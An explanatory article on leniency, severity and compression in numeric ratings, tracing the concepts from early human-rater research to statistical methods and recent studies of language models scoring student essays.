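# Leniency and central tendency in the numeric ratings AI assistants give to users' work

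## Two rating errors, and how human raters show them

Leniency and central tendency are two errors in numeric ratings. A lenient rater consistently gives marks that are too high. A rater with central tendency avoids the ends of the scale, so strong and weak work get nearly the same mark. Psychologists described both errors in human raters in the 1920s. They matter again now that people ask AI assistants (large language models, used in conversation or through a program) to score essays, code and job applications.

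Suppose a student asks an AI assistant to mark an essay out of 10 and gets an 8. If the assistant gives most essays a 4 or a 5, the student has written something unusual, but if it gives nearly every essay an 8, the student has learned almost nothing. To find out which is true, the student would have to see the assistant's ratings of other essays, and preferably also the marks that competent people gave them.

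### Four raters and ten essays

The table shows four imaginary raters who marked the same ten essays from 0 to 10. The accurate rater's marks are also the reference marks, meaning the human marks (or averages of several human marks) that a rating is compared against. The standard deviation measures how far a rater's marks typically lie from that rater's average.

| Rater | Ratings of essays 1 to 10 | Average | Standard deviation |
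|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| Lenient | 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 9, 10 | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| Central tendency | 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| "Everything gets a 7 or 8" | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 7.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose a lenient rater adds two points to every essay. The average is then two points too high, a gap called the offset. The differences between the essays' marks are unchanged, so anyone who knows about the habit can subtract two and recover the right marks. Severity is the same error in the other direction, such as taking two points off every essay.

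The rater with central tendency gives a 5 to six essays whose reference marks run from 3 to 7. This rater's average is exactly right, so checking the average would not reveal the error. No arithmetic on the six 5s can recover the differences between those essays.

Compression is the wider term, covering any ratings that spread less than the reference marks, wherever on the scale they bunch. In *Rating the Ratings*, a review of rating research, Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) made the same distinction, using "central tendency" only for bunching at the midpoint and "restriction of range" for bunching anywhere. The distinction matters for the most common complaint about AI assistants' ratings, that everything gets a 7 or 8. Such ratings combine an offset with compression. Subtracting 2.5 from each would correct the average but leave only 4.5s and 5.5s, so the best essay would still tie with an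 ordinary one. The two middle rows of the table show that either error can occur without the other.

The accurate rater gives an 8 only to the best essay. The lenient rater gives an 8 to an essay that deserves a 6, and the rater who uses only 7s and 8s gives an 8 to half of the ten essays.

Halo is a different kind of error, in which a rater's overall impression of an essay influences the scores for its separate qualities. For example, a marker who admires an essay's argument may also give it high marks for spelling, even though the spelling is poor. Detecting halo requires more than one score per essay.

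### Where the terms come from

Saal and colleagues count Edward Thorndike's 1920 work on halo among the first landmarks in the study of rating errors. The early textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* gives some of Thorndike's figures from one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets. The scores for intelligence correlated at .51 with those for physique and at .64 with those for character (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Intelligence and physique may be related, but hardly that strongly.

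In 1922 Kingsbury described two more rating faults, without trying to measure either. Some raters mark high and others low, and some have a "fear of making distinctions". Kneeland introduced the word "lenient" in 1929 for raters who stay well above the midpoint, and Ford introduced "severe" in 1931. Laboratory psychologists had already found that judgments shift towards the middle even when nobody's feelings are at stake. In experiments published in 1910, observers looked at a square of card and then picked its match from a display. Their judgments shifted towards the middle of the series they had seen, so they judged the same square to be larger when it was the smallest in its series than when it was the largest.

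Researchers took longer to agree on how to measure the errors. Saal and colleagues reviewed more than 20 articles from 1975 to 1977 and found three measures of leniency in use: how far the average lay from the midpoint of the scale, how much of the variation came from differences between raters, and how lopsided the distribution was. They had police sergeants rate their subordinates on two kinds of form, and which form came out as less lenient depended on whether they used the average or the lopsidedness. They proposed separating measures of level (averages), measures of dispersion (spread) and measures of how scores for several qualities move together, which is where halo belongs. If half the raters mark high and the other half mark low, the overall average sits at the midpoint and hides both the leniency and the severity.

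Myford and Wolfe's *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003) describes a statistical method for finding such errors in real marking. In the many-facet Rasch model, the chance that an essay gets a given score rather than the one below it depends on the writer's ability, the task's difficulty and the rater's severity, all placed on one scale. Because the model estimates these together, a rater who happened to get weak essays need not appear severe, provided that raters have some essays in common. Central tendency appears separately, as scores that vary less than the model predicts. An earlier report, *Detecting Rater Effects with a Multi-Faceted Rating Scale Model* (1997), also treated harshness and centrality as separate dimensions, so a rater could fall anywhere on each. Jiao, Song and Lee later used the method to compare people with language models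 in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2025).

Specialists generally regard severity and leniency as the most pervasive and harmful rater effects, according to the guest editorial *Rater effects*. That ranking makes sense for an examination with a fixed pass mark, where a two-point shift can change who passes. It fits less well when one rater scores a stack of applications to find the best five. Scoring every application too high or too low by the same amount doesn't change their order, but compressing the scores makes the best ones harder to pick out.

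### When a high or narrow distribution is no error

A high average is correct if the essays are good, and a narrow spread is correct if they are similar in quality, as ten essays from the top class of a selective school may well be. Saal and colleagues objected for this reason to comparing average ratings with the midpoint of the scale. The comparison is only valid if average performance belongs at the midpoint, but employers select and train their staff to perform better than that.

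*Getting Rid of Performance Ratings* (Adler, Campion and colleagues, 2016), a published debate over whether firms should abolish ratings, contains a blunter version of this argument. The side favoring abolition argued that if one manager gives 4s and 5s and another gives 2s and 3s, either may be rating inaccurately, or the first may have better employees, and there may be no way even in principle to tell. They also noted that there is little evidence that ratings free of leniency or halo measure performance any better than ratings full of them.

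The objection is sound for anyone who has only the ratings, but it is much weaker when several raters mark the same work. Two managers cannot easily swap staff for a year, but any number of markers can score the same essay. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score the same 977 Portuguese-language essays. The harshest and most generous models were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale, a gap that differences in essay quality cannot explain. The models' scores correlated about equally well with the human marks, at .47 to .56, so checking correlation alone would have missed the gap.

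The comparison cannot prove that the human marks are right. The people who give the reference marks may be lenient themselves, and an offset is always relative to someone's marks.

### Ratings inside firms

Human rating habits are best documented in staff appraisal. *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) gathers published rating distributions from firms that use five-point scales. Managers rarely use the lowest two levels. The most common rating is the middle level or the one above it, and far more employees are rated in the upper part of the scale than in the lower.

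Frederiksen, Lange and Kriechel's *Subjective Performance Evaluations and Employee Careers* found much the same in the personnel records of six large companies, including an Italian bank, a Dutch aircraft maker and a pharmaceutical company. The records span 1969 to 2011. Nearly all the companies used a five- or six-point scale, and typically more than 95 percent of the ratings fell on three values at its upper end.

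Nobody has reference marks for those employees, so we can't rule out that large firms employ few people who deserve a 1 or a 2. But differences in staff cannot fully explain the ratings, because Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange (2017), in *Supervisors and Performance Management Systems*, found that supervisors in one Scandinavian firm varied widely in how they rated subordinates of similar quality.

Ratings that fall in a narrow range can still be informative. In all six companies, people with higher ratings earned more and were promoted more often, and people with lower ratings were more likely to leave. Frederiksen, Lange and Kriechel therefore interpret the ratings as rankings within narrow peer groups rather than as absolute measures of performance. If so, a 3 can mean different things in different groups, and the difference between a 3 and a 4 has no fixed size.

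Adler and colleagues list several reasons why managers inflate ratings. A manager may want to avoid a confrontation, spare an employee later harm or escape the paperwork of a disciplinary case. High ratings also bring the team more money and make its manager look competent, and a manager may even inflate a poor employee's rating so that another department will take the person. Managers sometimes underrate employees too, for instance to build a file for a dismissal. Few firms reward accuracy or punish inflation. Money seems to affect ratings even among strangers. In an experiment by Kusterer and Sliwka with online workers, raters were substantially lenient when they knew that their rating would decide a worker's bonus.

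Uncertainty is the less obvious cause of leniency. Golman and Bhatia (2012), in *Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression*, model a manager who wants to be accurate, sees performance only through noisy signals and feels worse about rating someone too low than too high. Given those preferences, the manager's best choice is to rate above the most likely value. Both the noise and the unequal regret are necessary, since the manager would otherwise have either no error to guard against or no reason to err upwards.

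Ratings can also cluster near the average because a manager is honestly cautious about noise, rather than kind or timid. Suppose a team's average is 3, and luck contributes as much to the differences the manager sees as true performance does. An employee who looks like a 5 has then probably had some good luck, and under the usual bell-curve assumptions the best single guess of their true performance is a 4. If the manager rates everyone this way, the ratings will spread about 30 percent less than true performance, even though each one is the best guess available.

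### How an assistant arrives at a number

A language model writes its reply in small pieces of text, drawing each one from probabilities it computes from the request, the essay, and whatever it has already written. A rating such as 8 is produced the same way. When the request comes from a program, the programmer usually sets the scale in the prompt and restricts the form of the answer. Rilke and Sliwka told their model to return only a number. Sunkavalli gave each model a rubric (a written description of what work must show to earn each score) and asked for the scores in a compact machine-readable format. Sunkavalli also sent every essay at least three times, since one model can return different scores for the same text.

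In a fresh conversation, the assistant has one essay and no others to compare it with, so its sense of what deserves an 8 has to come from its training and the wording of the request. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the assistant picks up human rating habits from its training data. People who write about performance tend to be positive and avoid harsh extremes, so a model trained on their writing learns to predict moderate or favourable verdicts. This is plausible, though a distribution of ratings cannot confirm it by itself. An assistant has no direct counterpart to a manager's worries about bonuses and awkward meetings, but its training data may well include texts written by managers who had those worries.

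The wording of the request also determines what kind of judgment the number expresses. A rating can measure the work against a standard, as in a driving test, where one candidate's result doesn't depend on how the others do. It can instead rank the work against other people's, like a finishing place in a race. Rilke and Sliwka used one scale of each kind. A 3 on the first meant "Meets Expectations", and a 5 on the second meant the best 20 percent of a named group.

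When work is rated against a standard, a page full of 8s might be correct, and only reference marks can show otherwise. When work is rated against a group, the share that belongs in each band is known beforehand, so an error can be detected without reference marks. For example, Rilke and Sliwka's model put 0.2 percent of the chief executives of large American companies in the bottom fifth. A weakness of group-based ratings is that they change with the group, so the same essay may be in the top tenth of a school year and the bottom half of a prize shortlist.

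A student who asks an assistant to "rate this essay out of 10" hasn't specified a standard to judge it by or a group of essays to compare it with. If the assistant gives it an 8, the student may take that to mean "comfortably above the pass mark" or "better than most essays", and the rating could be right in one sense and wrong in the other.

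## Measuring an assistant's ratings against human marks

Statistics computed from an assistant's ratings alone may describe the work instead of the assistant. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, check 180 short science answers against ten-item checklists. A common reliability coefficient was 0.52 for both the model's verdicts and the correct ones, because its value depended mainly on the set of answers. The model's leniency showed only when Zhu compared its verdicts with the correct ones. It had credited answers with 10.4 percent of the items they lacked and marked as missing 0.1 percent of the items they contained.

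### Collecting the marks

The first step is to gather work from the whole quality range, including failures and outstanding pieces, because a narrow sample makes any rater look worse at telling pieces apart. When Zhu simulated a judge with a fixed error rate, the judge's reliability ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

Ordinary work may include too few pieces with very high or very low marks, so some researchers pick equal numbers of pieces at each human mark. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) did this with clock drawings from a test for cognitive impairment. Such a sample works well for measuring the error at each mark. But it contains a larger share of extreme work than the assistant will be given in use, so averages, spreads and correlations computed from it need to be weighted to restore the usual proportions.

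Next, at least two people should mark each piece without seeing each other's marks or the assistant's. The average of their marks is steadier than any single mark, and the differences between them show how much agreement to expect from an assistant. The evaluator should also keep the separate marks, because one of the checks below requires them.

The test should then use the same prompt, rubric, model version and settings that users will get, because even a paraphrase can change the ratings. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubric, the order of the models from harshest to most generous stayed nearly the same in Portuguese but changed considerably in English. If users will see a single rating, the analysis should use single ratings too. Averaging several runs removes random variation, which makes the ratings look more accurate and more compressed than the ones users get.

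### Five measurements

Suppose an assistant marks a large batch of essays out of 100. The reference marks average 66, with a standard deviation of 8. The assistant's ratings average 72, with a standard deviation of 3, and they correlate with the reference marks at 0.5. The last two rows of the table assume bell-shaped distributions and a straight-line relation between the two sets of numbers.

| Measurement | How to compute it | In the example |
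|---|---|---|
| Offset | Average rating minus average reference mark | 72 − 66 = +6 |
| Spread ratio | Standard deviation of ratings divided by that of reference marks | 3 / 8 = 0.38 |
| Correlation | How closely ratings and reference marks rise together | 0.5 |
| Category use | Share of ratings in each band of the scale | Almost none below 60, against 23% of reference marks |
| Error at each reference level | Average rating minus reference mark, for essays with the same reference mark | +19 at 50, +6 at 66, −7 at 82 |

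The offset and the spread ratio measure leniency and compression, respectively. With 100 essays, the margin of error on this offset is about ±1.4 points, so even a modest sample would establish that the assistant is lenient. Studies of automated marking often express the offset in standard deviations to compare results from different scales, as *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) does. Dividing this offset by the standard deviation of the reference marks gives 0.75.

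The combined effect of leniency and compression depends on the grade boundary. If a distinction starts at 75, about 13 percent of the essays deserve one and the assistant awards one to 16 percent. The two errors nearly cancel there, so a college that checked only its distinctions would find little wrong. If the pass mark is 60, nearly a quarter of the essays should fail, but the assistant fails almost none.

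This assistant is six points lenient on average, but only the writers of weaker essays benefit. An essay with a reference mark of 50 gets 69 on average, which is 19 points too high, while one with a reference mark of 82 gets 75, which is 7 points too low.

### What the error consists of

A single figure for the total error is the mean squared error: subtract each reference mark from its rating, square the difference, and average the squares. Fujisaki, Honda and Ueda (2022), in *A simple cognitive method to improve the prediction of matters of taste*, use a formula that splits it into three parts. Writing s_x for the standard deviation of the ratings, s_y for that of the reference marks and r for the correlation, it is:

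mean squared error = offset² + (s_x − r·s_y)² + (1 − r²)·s_y²

In the example this gives 36 + 1 + 48 = 85.

The 36 comes from leniency, and subtracting six points from every rating would remove it. The 1 comes from the ratings having the wrong spread for a rater of this accuracy. The 48 comes from differences between essays that the ratings do not capture. With a correlation of 0.5, the ratings account for a quarter of the variance in the reference marks (0.5² = 0.25), which leaves three quarters of the 64 unexplained. Shifting or stretching the ratings cannot reduce the 48.

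For comparison, someone who gave every essay a 66 without reading it would have a mean squared error of 64. The assistant's error is higher, at 85, even though its ratings contain information about the essays. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026), a paper on evaluating forecasts, groups the terms in a way that explains this. The assistant's error equals the 64, minus 16 for what the ratings reveal about the differences between essays, plus 37 for misuse of the scale, of which 36 is leniency. Forecasters also express the comparison as a skill score, which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for a constant forecast at the average. The assistant scores −0.33 by the formula in the documentation of climpred, a software library for checking climate forecasts. Subtracting the offset from its ratings would cut its error to 49 and raise the score to 0.23.

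### Why the usual statistics miss the errors

Correlation does not measure offset or spread. Adding 20 points to every rating, or halving each rating's distance from the average, leaves a correlation of 0.5 unchanged. *Assessing the accuracy of predictive models for numerical data* argues against comparing models by correlation because models with equal correlations can differ greatly in accuracy.

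Most studies of automated essay marking report quadratically weighted kappa instead. This statistic compares the squared disagreements between two raters with those that would arise if someone paired their marks at random. Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance agreement scores 0. Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, derived a simpler version of the usual definition, which in terms of averages and spreads comes to:

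kappa = 1 − mean squared error / (s_x² + s_y² + offset²)

The example assistant's kappa is 1 − 85/109 = 0.22, which is "fair agreement" by the conventional labels listed in *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026). But very different assistants can have the same kappa. The table shows three that do, all with ratings that correlate at 0.5 with the reference marks.

| Assistant | Offset | Standard deviation | Kappa | Mean squared error |
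|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | +6 | 3 | 0.22 | 85 |
| Very lenient, full spread | +12.8 | 8 | 0.22 | 228 |
| Right average, nearly constant | 0 | 1.9 | 0.22 | 52 |

The very lenient assistant's ratings need to be lowered by a fixed amount, and the nearly constant assistant's ratings need to be spread out. Kappa is more informative than correlation because both faults affect it, but a low value doesn't identify which fault is present.

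Kappa also becomes unstable when most ratings fall in one category, such as when everything gets an 8. The agreement expected by chance is then almost as high as the actual agreement, and *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) describes how small changes can shift kappa widely, even below zero. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports cases where language models gave mostly identical verdicts but had chance-corrected agreement near zero. Raw agreement can instead be misleadingly high. According to *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2021), giving every essay the most common score can produce 60 percent accuracy or more, with a kappa of exactly 0.

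The share of ratings "within one point" of the human mark is the easiest figure to raise by giving ratings near the middle of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, a rater who always gives a 3 is within one point of every essay with a human mark of 2, 3 or 4. In the running example, the assistant's rating would be within ten points of the human mark for about 70 percent of the essays, while a constant rating of 66 would be within ten points for 79 percent.

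*LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) reports how often the model's score fell within one point of the human's, in addition to kappa, because both sets of scores bunched near their averages and kappa can mislead in such cases. That concern is justified, but bunching also makes it easier for scores to agree within one point by chance. In the clock-drawing study, GPT-5 came within one level of the human score 92 percent of the time but still missed most of the drawings that deserved the lowest or highest score.

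### How much compression is justified

The spread term in the error formula, (s_x − r·s_y)², is zero when the ratings have a standard deviation of r·s_y, which in the example is 0.5 × 8 = 4. The assistant's squared error is therefore smallest when its ratings have half the spread of the reference marks.

Essays that this assistant judges to be one standard deviation above average have reference marks only half a standard deviation above average, so the best guess for such an essay is 70 rather than 74. If the assistant's judgments had no correlation with the reference marks, the best guess for every essay would be the average mark, 66.

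Fujisaki and colleagues found this effect in people. Their participants rated paintings or music and also estimated what the general public would think. The average of a participant's two numbers predicted other people's ratings better than the participant's own opinion did. Of the three terms, only the spread term clearly fell in both studies, and it fell by about half for music. The participants' own opinions had been too spread out to serve as predictions.

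Fitting a straight line that predicts the reference marks from the ratings separates this rational shrinkage from excess compression. The line's slope is r·s_y / s_x, or 0.5 × 8 / 3 = 1.33. Two essays whose ratings differ by three points therefore differ by four points in their reference marks on average, so the ratings understate the differences the assistant has detected. A slope of 1 means no excess compression, and a slope below 1 means that the ratings are more spread out than their accuracy justifies. The assistant's standard deviation is five points smaller than the human markers', and uncertainty justifies four of those points, leaving one as excess.

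It matters which variable the line predicts. If it predicts the ratings from the reference marks, a shallow slope shows that the ratings are compressed but not whether they are compressed too much. That slope is 0.19 here, and it would be only 0.25 if the ratings had the ideal standard deviation of 4.

Testing whether the slope differs from 1 takes more essays than estimating the offset. With 100 essays, an estimated slope of 1.33 has a plausible range of about 0.9 to 1.8, which includes 1. Ruling out a true slope of 1 would take about 200 essays. The result also depends on how widely the reference marks vary. If their standard deviation were 4 instead of 8, and the assistant responded to quality as before with the same amount of random variation, its correlation would fall to 0.28 and its slope to 0.41. The same assistant would then be spreading its ratings too widely.

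There is also a good case against shrinkage. Squared error measures how far each rating is from the essay's mark, but exam boards also care about how many candidates get each grade. If distinctions start at 75, ratings with the right average and a standard deviation of 4 would give distinctions to about 1 percent of candidates, although 13 percent deserve them. Shrinkage also treats candidates unequally when a board uses several raters, because accurate raters have less reason to shrink their ratings and so give strong candidates higher ones. And a student who gets a 70 will probably read the grade description for a 70 without suspecting that the rating was shrunk from a higher one.

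Some statistics also improve when ratings use the full range. Once the offset is removed, kappa is highest when the ratings and the human marks have the same spread, and Vaughn and Justice show that it then equals the correlation. In the example, kappa would be 0.5 if the ratings had a standard deviation of 8 and 0.4 if they had a standard deviation of 4. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) splits the squared error of forecasts so that one term is the squared difference between the two spreads. In the example, the offset contributes 36, the mismatch in spread 25 and imperfect correlation 24. A perfect forecast has to match the spread of the outcomes, as that paper points out, but matching it can increase the error of an imperfect forecast. With no offset, widening the ratings' standard deviation from 4 to 8 removes a mismatch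 term of 16 but raises the correlation term from 32 to 64, so the total error rises from 48 to 64.

Which spread is better depends on what the ratings are for. The shrunken ratings are better for a student who wants to know what a teacher would probably give, while a board that has to award the right number of distinctions needs the full range. Either works for picking the best five applications, because stretching the ratings doesn't change their order. Stretching also doesn't improve the assistant's judgment. If its ratings have the full spread and a correlation of 0.5 with human marks, only about 36 percent of the essays it gives a distinction would have earned one from the human markers.

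### Regression to the mean and the two-marker check

Errors at each reference level can also mislead, because human marks are partly due to chance. Suppose the reference marks in the example come from one marker, and a second marker's marks have the same average and spread and correlate with the first marker's at 0.75. This correlation is realistic, since trained markers' scores in Sunkavalli's English essay sets correlated at 0.62 to 0.77.

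The second marker gives an average of 78 to the essays that the first marker gave an 82, because some of those essays are that good and others were marked generously. Likewise, the second marker gives an average of 54 to the essays that the first gave a 50. This is regression to the mean, and neither marker has done anything wrong. An assistant that measured quality perfectly would also average 78 and 54 on those essays, so anyone who compared it with the first marker alone would conclude that it marks strong essays four points too low and weak ones four points too high.

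The remedy is to sort the essays by one marker's marks and measure the assistant's error against a second marker's. The second marker's random errors are unrelated to the sorting, so they average out within each group.

| First marker's mark | Second marker's average | Assistant's average | Error against first marker | Error against second marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 54 | 69 | +19 | +15 |
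| 66 | 66 | 72 | +6 | +6 |
| 82 | 78 | 75 | −7 | −3 |

The assistant's error changes by 26 points between the weak and the strong essays when measured against the first marker, and by 18 when measured against the second. Chance errors in the first marker's marks therefore account for 8 of the 26 points, and the other 18 are real compression in the assistant's ratings.

Sunkavalli used this check on real essays and found compression on some tasks but not others. As a control, Sunkavalli put the first marker's own marks through the same calculation. In the table, the first marker's marks are 4 points below the second's on the weak essays and 4 points above on the strong ones. Luck in the sorting makes the first marker's marks look too spread out, which is the opposite of the assistant's pattern.

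The two-marker check removes luck from the human marks, but an assistant that shrinks its ratings rationally will still show compression. Judging whether the compression is excessive requires the slope of 1.33. Luck in the human marks doesn't bias that slope, because it averages out among essays the assistant rated the same.

### The many-facet Rasch model

If every marker and the assistant have rated every essay, averages are enough to compare their severity. When markers have divided the pile, the many-facet Rasch model can allow for the differences between their batches. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, use it in this form:

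log(P_k / P_k−1) = quality − rater severity − criterion difficulty − threshold_k

P_k is the chance that a piece gets score k on some criterion, such as coherence, and P_k−1 is the chance that it gets the score just below. Criterion difficulty is how hard it is to score well on that criterion compared with others. The threshold is the extra difficulty of reaching score k from the one below. All four quantities are measured in logits, a logit being the logarithm of the odds.

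Suppose an essay has a quality of 2, the rater's severity is 0.5, the criterion's difficulty is 0.5 and the threshold between a 3 and a 4 is 1. The right-hand side is then 0, so a 3 and a 4 are equally likely. For a rater one logit more severe, the right-hand side is −1. If that rater gives the essay either a 3 or a 4, the chance of a 4 is 27 percent instead of 50.

The severity estimates measure leniency relative to a zero point. Sunkavalli set the human marks' severity to zero, so each model's estimate is its distance from the human standard. On that scale, the 219-point gap between the harshest and most generous models was 2.72 logits. Without human marks in the analysis, the estimates show only which assistants are harsher than others.

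The thresholds show how a rater uses the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, with severity and difficulty at zero, a 3 is the most likely score for any essay whose quality lies between the thresholds for a 3 and a 4. Moving those thresholds from −1 and +1 to −3 and +3 widens this range from two logits to six. The rater then shows central tendency, because a 3 becomes the most likely score for many essays that other raters would separate. To find this in one assistant, an analyst has to estimate its thresholds separately. The standard model also assumes that all raters are equally consistent. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) calls this assumption potentially unrealistic and presents an extended model that gives each rater separate thresholds and a separate estimate of how strongly the scores respond to quality.

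Thresholds can also come out in the wrong order, so that some score is never the most likely at any level of quality. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models answer ten questions about each of 5,990 social media comments to measure how hateful the comments were. For the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the thresholds followed no general order. The models still agreed well with one another on most questions, including the one about violence, so agreement among assistants does not prove that they use every point of a scale sensibly.

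Cong and colleagues fitted the statistical model separately to human ratings and to 17 language models' ratings of 1,600 news summaries. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at .37. The sizes of the gaps between actual and predicted scores, measured for each summary and criterion, correlated at only .15, so the cases that were hard for people to rate were mostly different from those that were hard for the language models.

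When the residuals are large or strongly patterned, the estimates need checking against simpler figures. In Sunkavalli's data, the scores for an essay's separate qualities were more strongly correlated than the statistical model assumes, a possible sign of halo. Sunkavalli therefore used the model only to describe the data and compared its results with plain averages, which ranked the assistants in the same order of severity.

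## What studies of essay marking have found

Early studies of language models as essay markers often found them lenient. In *Can AI grade your essays?* (Seßler, Fürstenberg and colleagues, 2025), 37 German teachers and five models rated 20 stories by secondary school pupils on a scale from 1 to 6. The teachers' ratings averaged 3.65. GPT-4's averaged 4.34, and those of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, averaged 4.41, even though o1-preview ranked the stories much as the teachers did (a rank correlation of .74). Both models' ratings were also somewhat compressed, with spread ratios a little under 0.8.

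Ratings from Llama 3 and Mixtral, two models that anyone can download, looked far more compressed, with spread ratios of about 0.5. This is partly because the researchers averaged ten ratings of each story. Each model's repeated ratings barely agreed with one another, so averaging cancelled most of the differences between stories.

Not every study has found leniency. *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* (Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues, 2025) reports that when GPT-4o scored about 5,200 essays by American school students from 1 to 6, its averages were close to the human ones. However, it gave more 3s and 4s than the human markers did, fewer 1s, 2s and 5s, and no 6s, although the prompt included a sample essay for each score and the percentage of essays that received it. The lack of 6s affected few writers, since human markers give a 6 to only 0.61 percent of these essays,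 or about 30 in 5,200.

Studies from 2026 find leniency in some settings and severity in others, while compression turns up in most of them.

### Fifty essays and four ways of asking

Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, tested two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, on 50 essays of about 1,500 words by first-year bioscience students at a British university. The researchers picked the essays from a pool of 450 to cover low, medium and high marks, although the pool held few essays with marks below 50 or above 80. An academic had already marked each essay on seven criteria, such as content and organisation. The models marked the same criteria through the ordinary web interface, and the researchers combined the seven ratings using the module's usual weights.

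The human marks averaged 66.1 out of 100. The table shows how far each model's average lay from that in the four conditions.

| What the model received | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| The rubric and the essay | +1.2 | −3.6 |
| The same, with all 50 essays in one chat | +7.1 | +7.3 |
| The rubric, the essay and human marks | +2 to +4 | +2 to +4 |
| The rubric, the essay, human marks and written feedback | +5.2 | +2 to +4 |

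Only the +1.2 is too small to distinguish from zero. For GPT-5.1 Instant, moving the essays into a single chat raised the average by 11 points, which is more than a degree class in British marking. Most marks on this module fall between 52 and 75, so a 7-point shift is a much bigger change than it would be if markers used the full scale.

Rating all the essays in a single chat also compressed the ratings most. The standard deviation of the overall ratings was smaller than that of the human marks in all eight cases, by 1.5 to 4.5 points, and the two single-chat cases had the largest reductions, 4.0 and 4.5. A teacher who pastes a whole class's essays into one conversation is using this condition, probably without thinking of it as a choice.

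Kay and colleagues speculate that the models recalibrated as they rated more essays, causing their ratings to drift upwards. Their data could be used to test this, because every condition used the same order of essays, but they did not analyse whether later essays got higher ratings. If later essays did, a student's result would depend partly on when their essay was rated.

The errors on individual essays were much larger than the averages suggest. The researchers' statistical model predicts that ChatGPT would give an essay with a human mark of 50 a rating of about 66, which is about 16 points too high, and an essay with a human mark of 80 a rating of about 67, which is about 13 points too low. The predicted ratings therefore differ by only about one point when the human marks differ by 30.

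Stretching the ratings over a wider range would not fix this, because they agreed so little with the human marks. The models were fairly consistent, though, in judgments that the academics mostly didn't share. When they marked 15 of the essays five times each, an essay's overall rating typically varied by only 1 to 2 points.

The weak part of this study is the human marks, because only one academic marked each essay. Regression to the mean therefore exaggerates the compression, although luck in the marks is unlikely to explain most of it. Even if a second marker's marks had correlated with the first's at only 0.5, a perfect judge of quality would still have put the two essays about 15 points apart. But nobody can tell from these data how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the models and how much from differences between the academics.

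Some errors on individual criteria also cancelled out in the average for the whole essay. GPT-4o rated content 16 points too high in the single chat and presentation 8 points too low when it had only the rubric and the essay. The ratings for individual criteria retained 28 to 76 percent of the variation in the human marks. The seven ratings could therefore mislead a student about what to work on, even if the overall rating is about right.

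### Different models, different offsets

Sunkavalli compared 12 models from four providers on 2,377 essays in two languages. The 977 Portuguese essays were practice pieces for Brazil's national secondary school exam, which awards up to 200 points for each of five competencies. The 1,400 English essays came from four sets in ASAP, a public collection of essays by American school students. Every model marked every essay in the sets it was given, so no model could look harsh because it had marked a weaker selection of them. The models had to answer with scores alone, without reasoning first.

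On the Portuguese essays, 11 of the 12 models were harsher than the reference marks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest, scoring 189 points below the human average on a 1,000-point scale. Only Meta's Llama 3.3 was lenient, by 30 points. The two models had similar correlations with the human marks despite the 219-point gap between them. The choice of model accounted for about 17 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 8 percent for random differences between repeated runs. A student disappointed with a score would therefore probably see a bigger change by switching models than by asking the same model again.

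The Portuguese reference marks come from websites where evaluators correct practice essays, and each essay has only one set of marks. Those evaluators may be generous, and some of the 11 models may be closer to the official standard than they are. Generous reference marks would shift every model's offset by the same amount, so the 219-point gap would not change.

The English essays have better reference marks because two trained people scored each one. The two scorers differed on average by no more than 1 percent of the score range. All 11 models tested in English were harsher than the human pair on all four sets of essays, by 1 to 42 percent of the range. The order of the models by harshness also changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the harshest in English, at 31 percent of the range on average, while Sonnet 4.6 was in the middle of the group.

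*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) found that the same model could be severe with one age group and lenient with another. The study used 1,545 essays from an Estonian national trial of computer-based exams for grades 9 and 12. Two people had scored each essay on nine criteria worth up to 3 points each, for a maximum of 27. The models scored each criterion in a separate request.

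For grade 9, the offsets from the human average ranged from −3.66 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to +1.71 for GPT-4.1, and o4-mini matched the human average exactly. For grade 12, both models tested were lenient. Gemini 2.0 Flash's offset rose from −1.11 in grade 9 to +1.73 in grade 12, and GPT-4.1's rose from +1.71 to +4.68.

The change in offset between the two grades may have come mostly from the human markers raising their standard. The rubrics are very similar, but markers are supposed to expect more of the older students, and the human average fell from 16.1 in grade 9 to 13.9 in grade 12. GPT-4.1's average rose from 17.8 to 18.6, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 15.0 to 15.7. Those increases would fit if the models applied roughly the same standard to both grades and gave the older students higher marks for slightly better writing.

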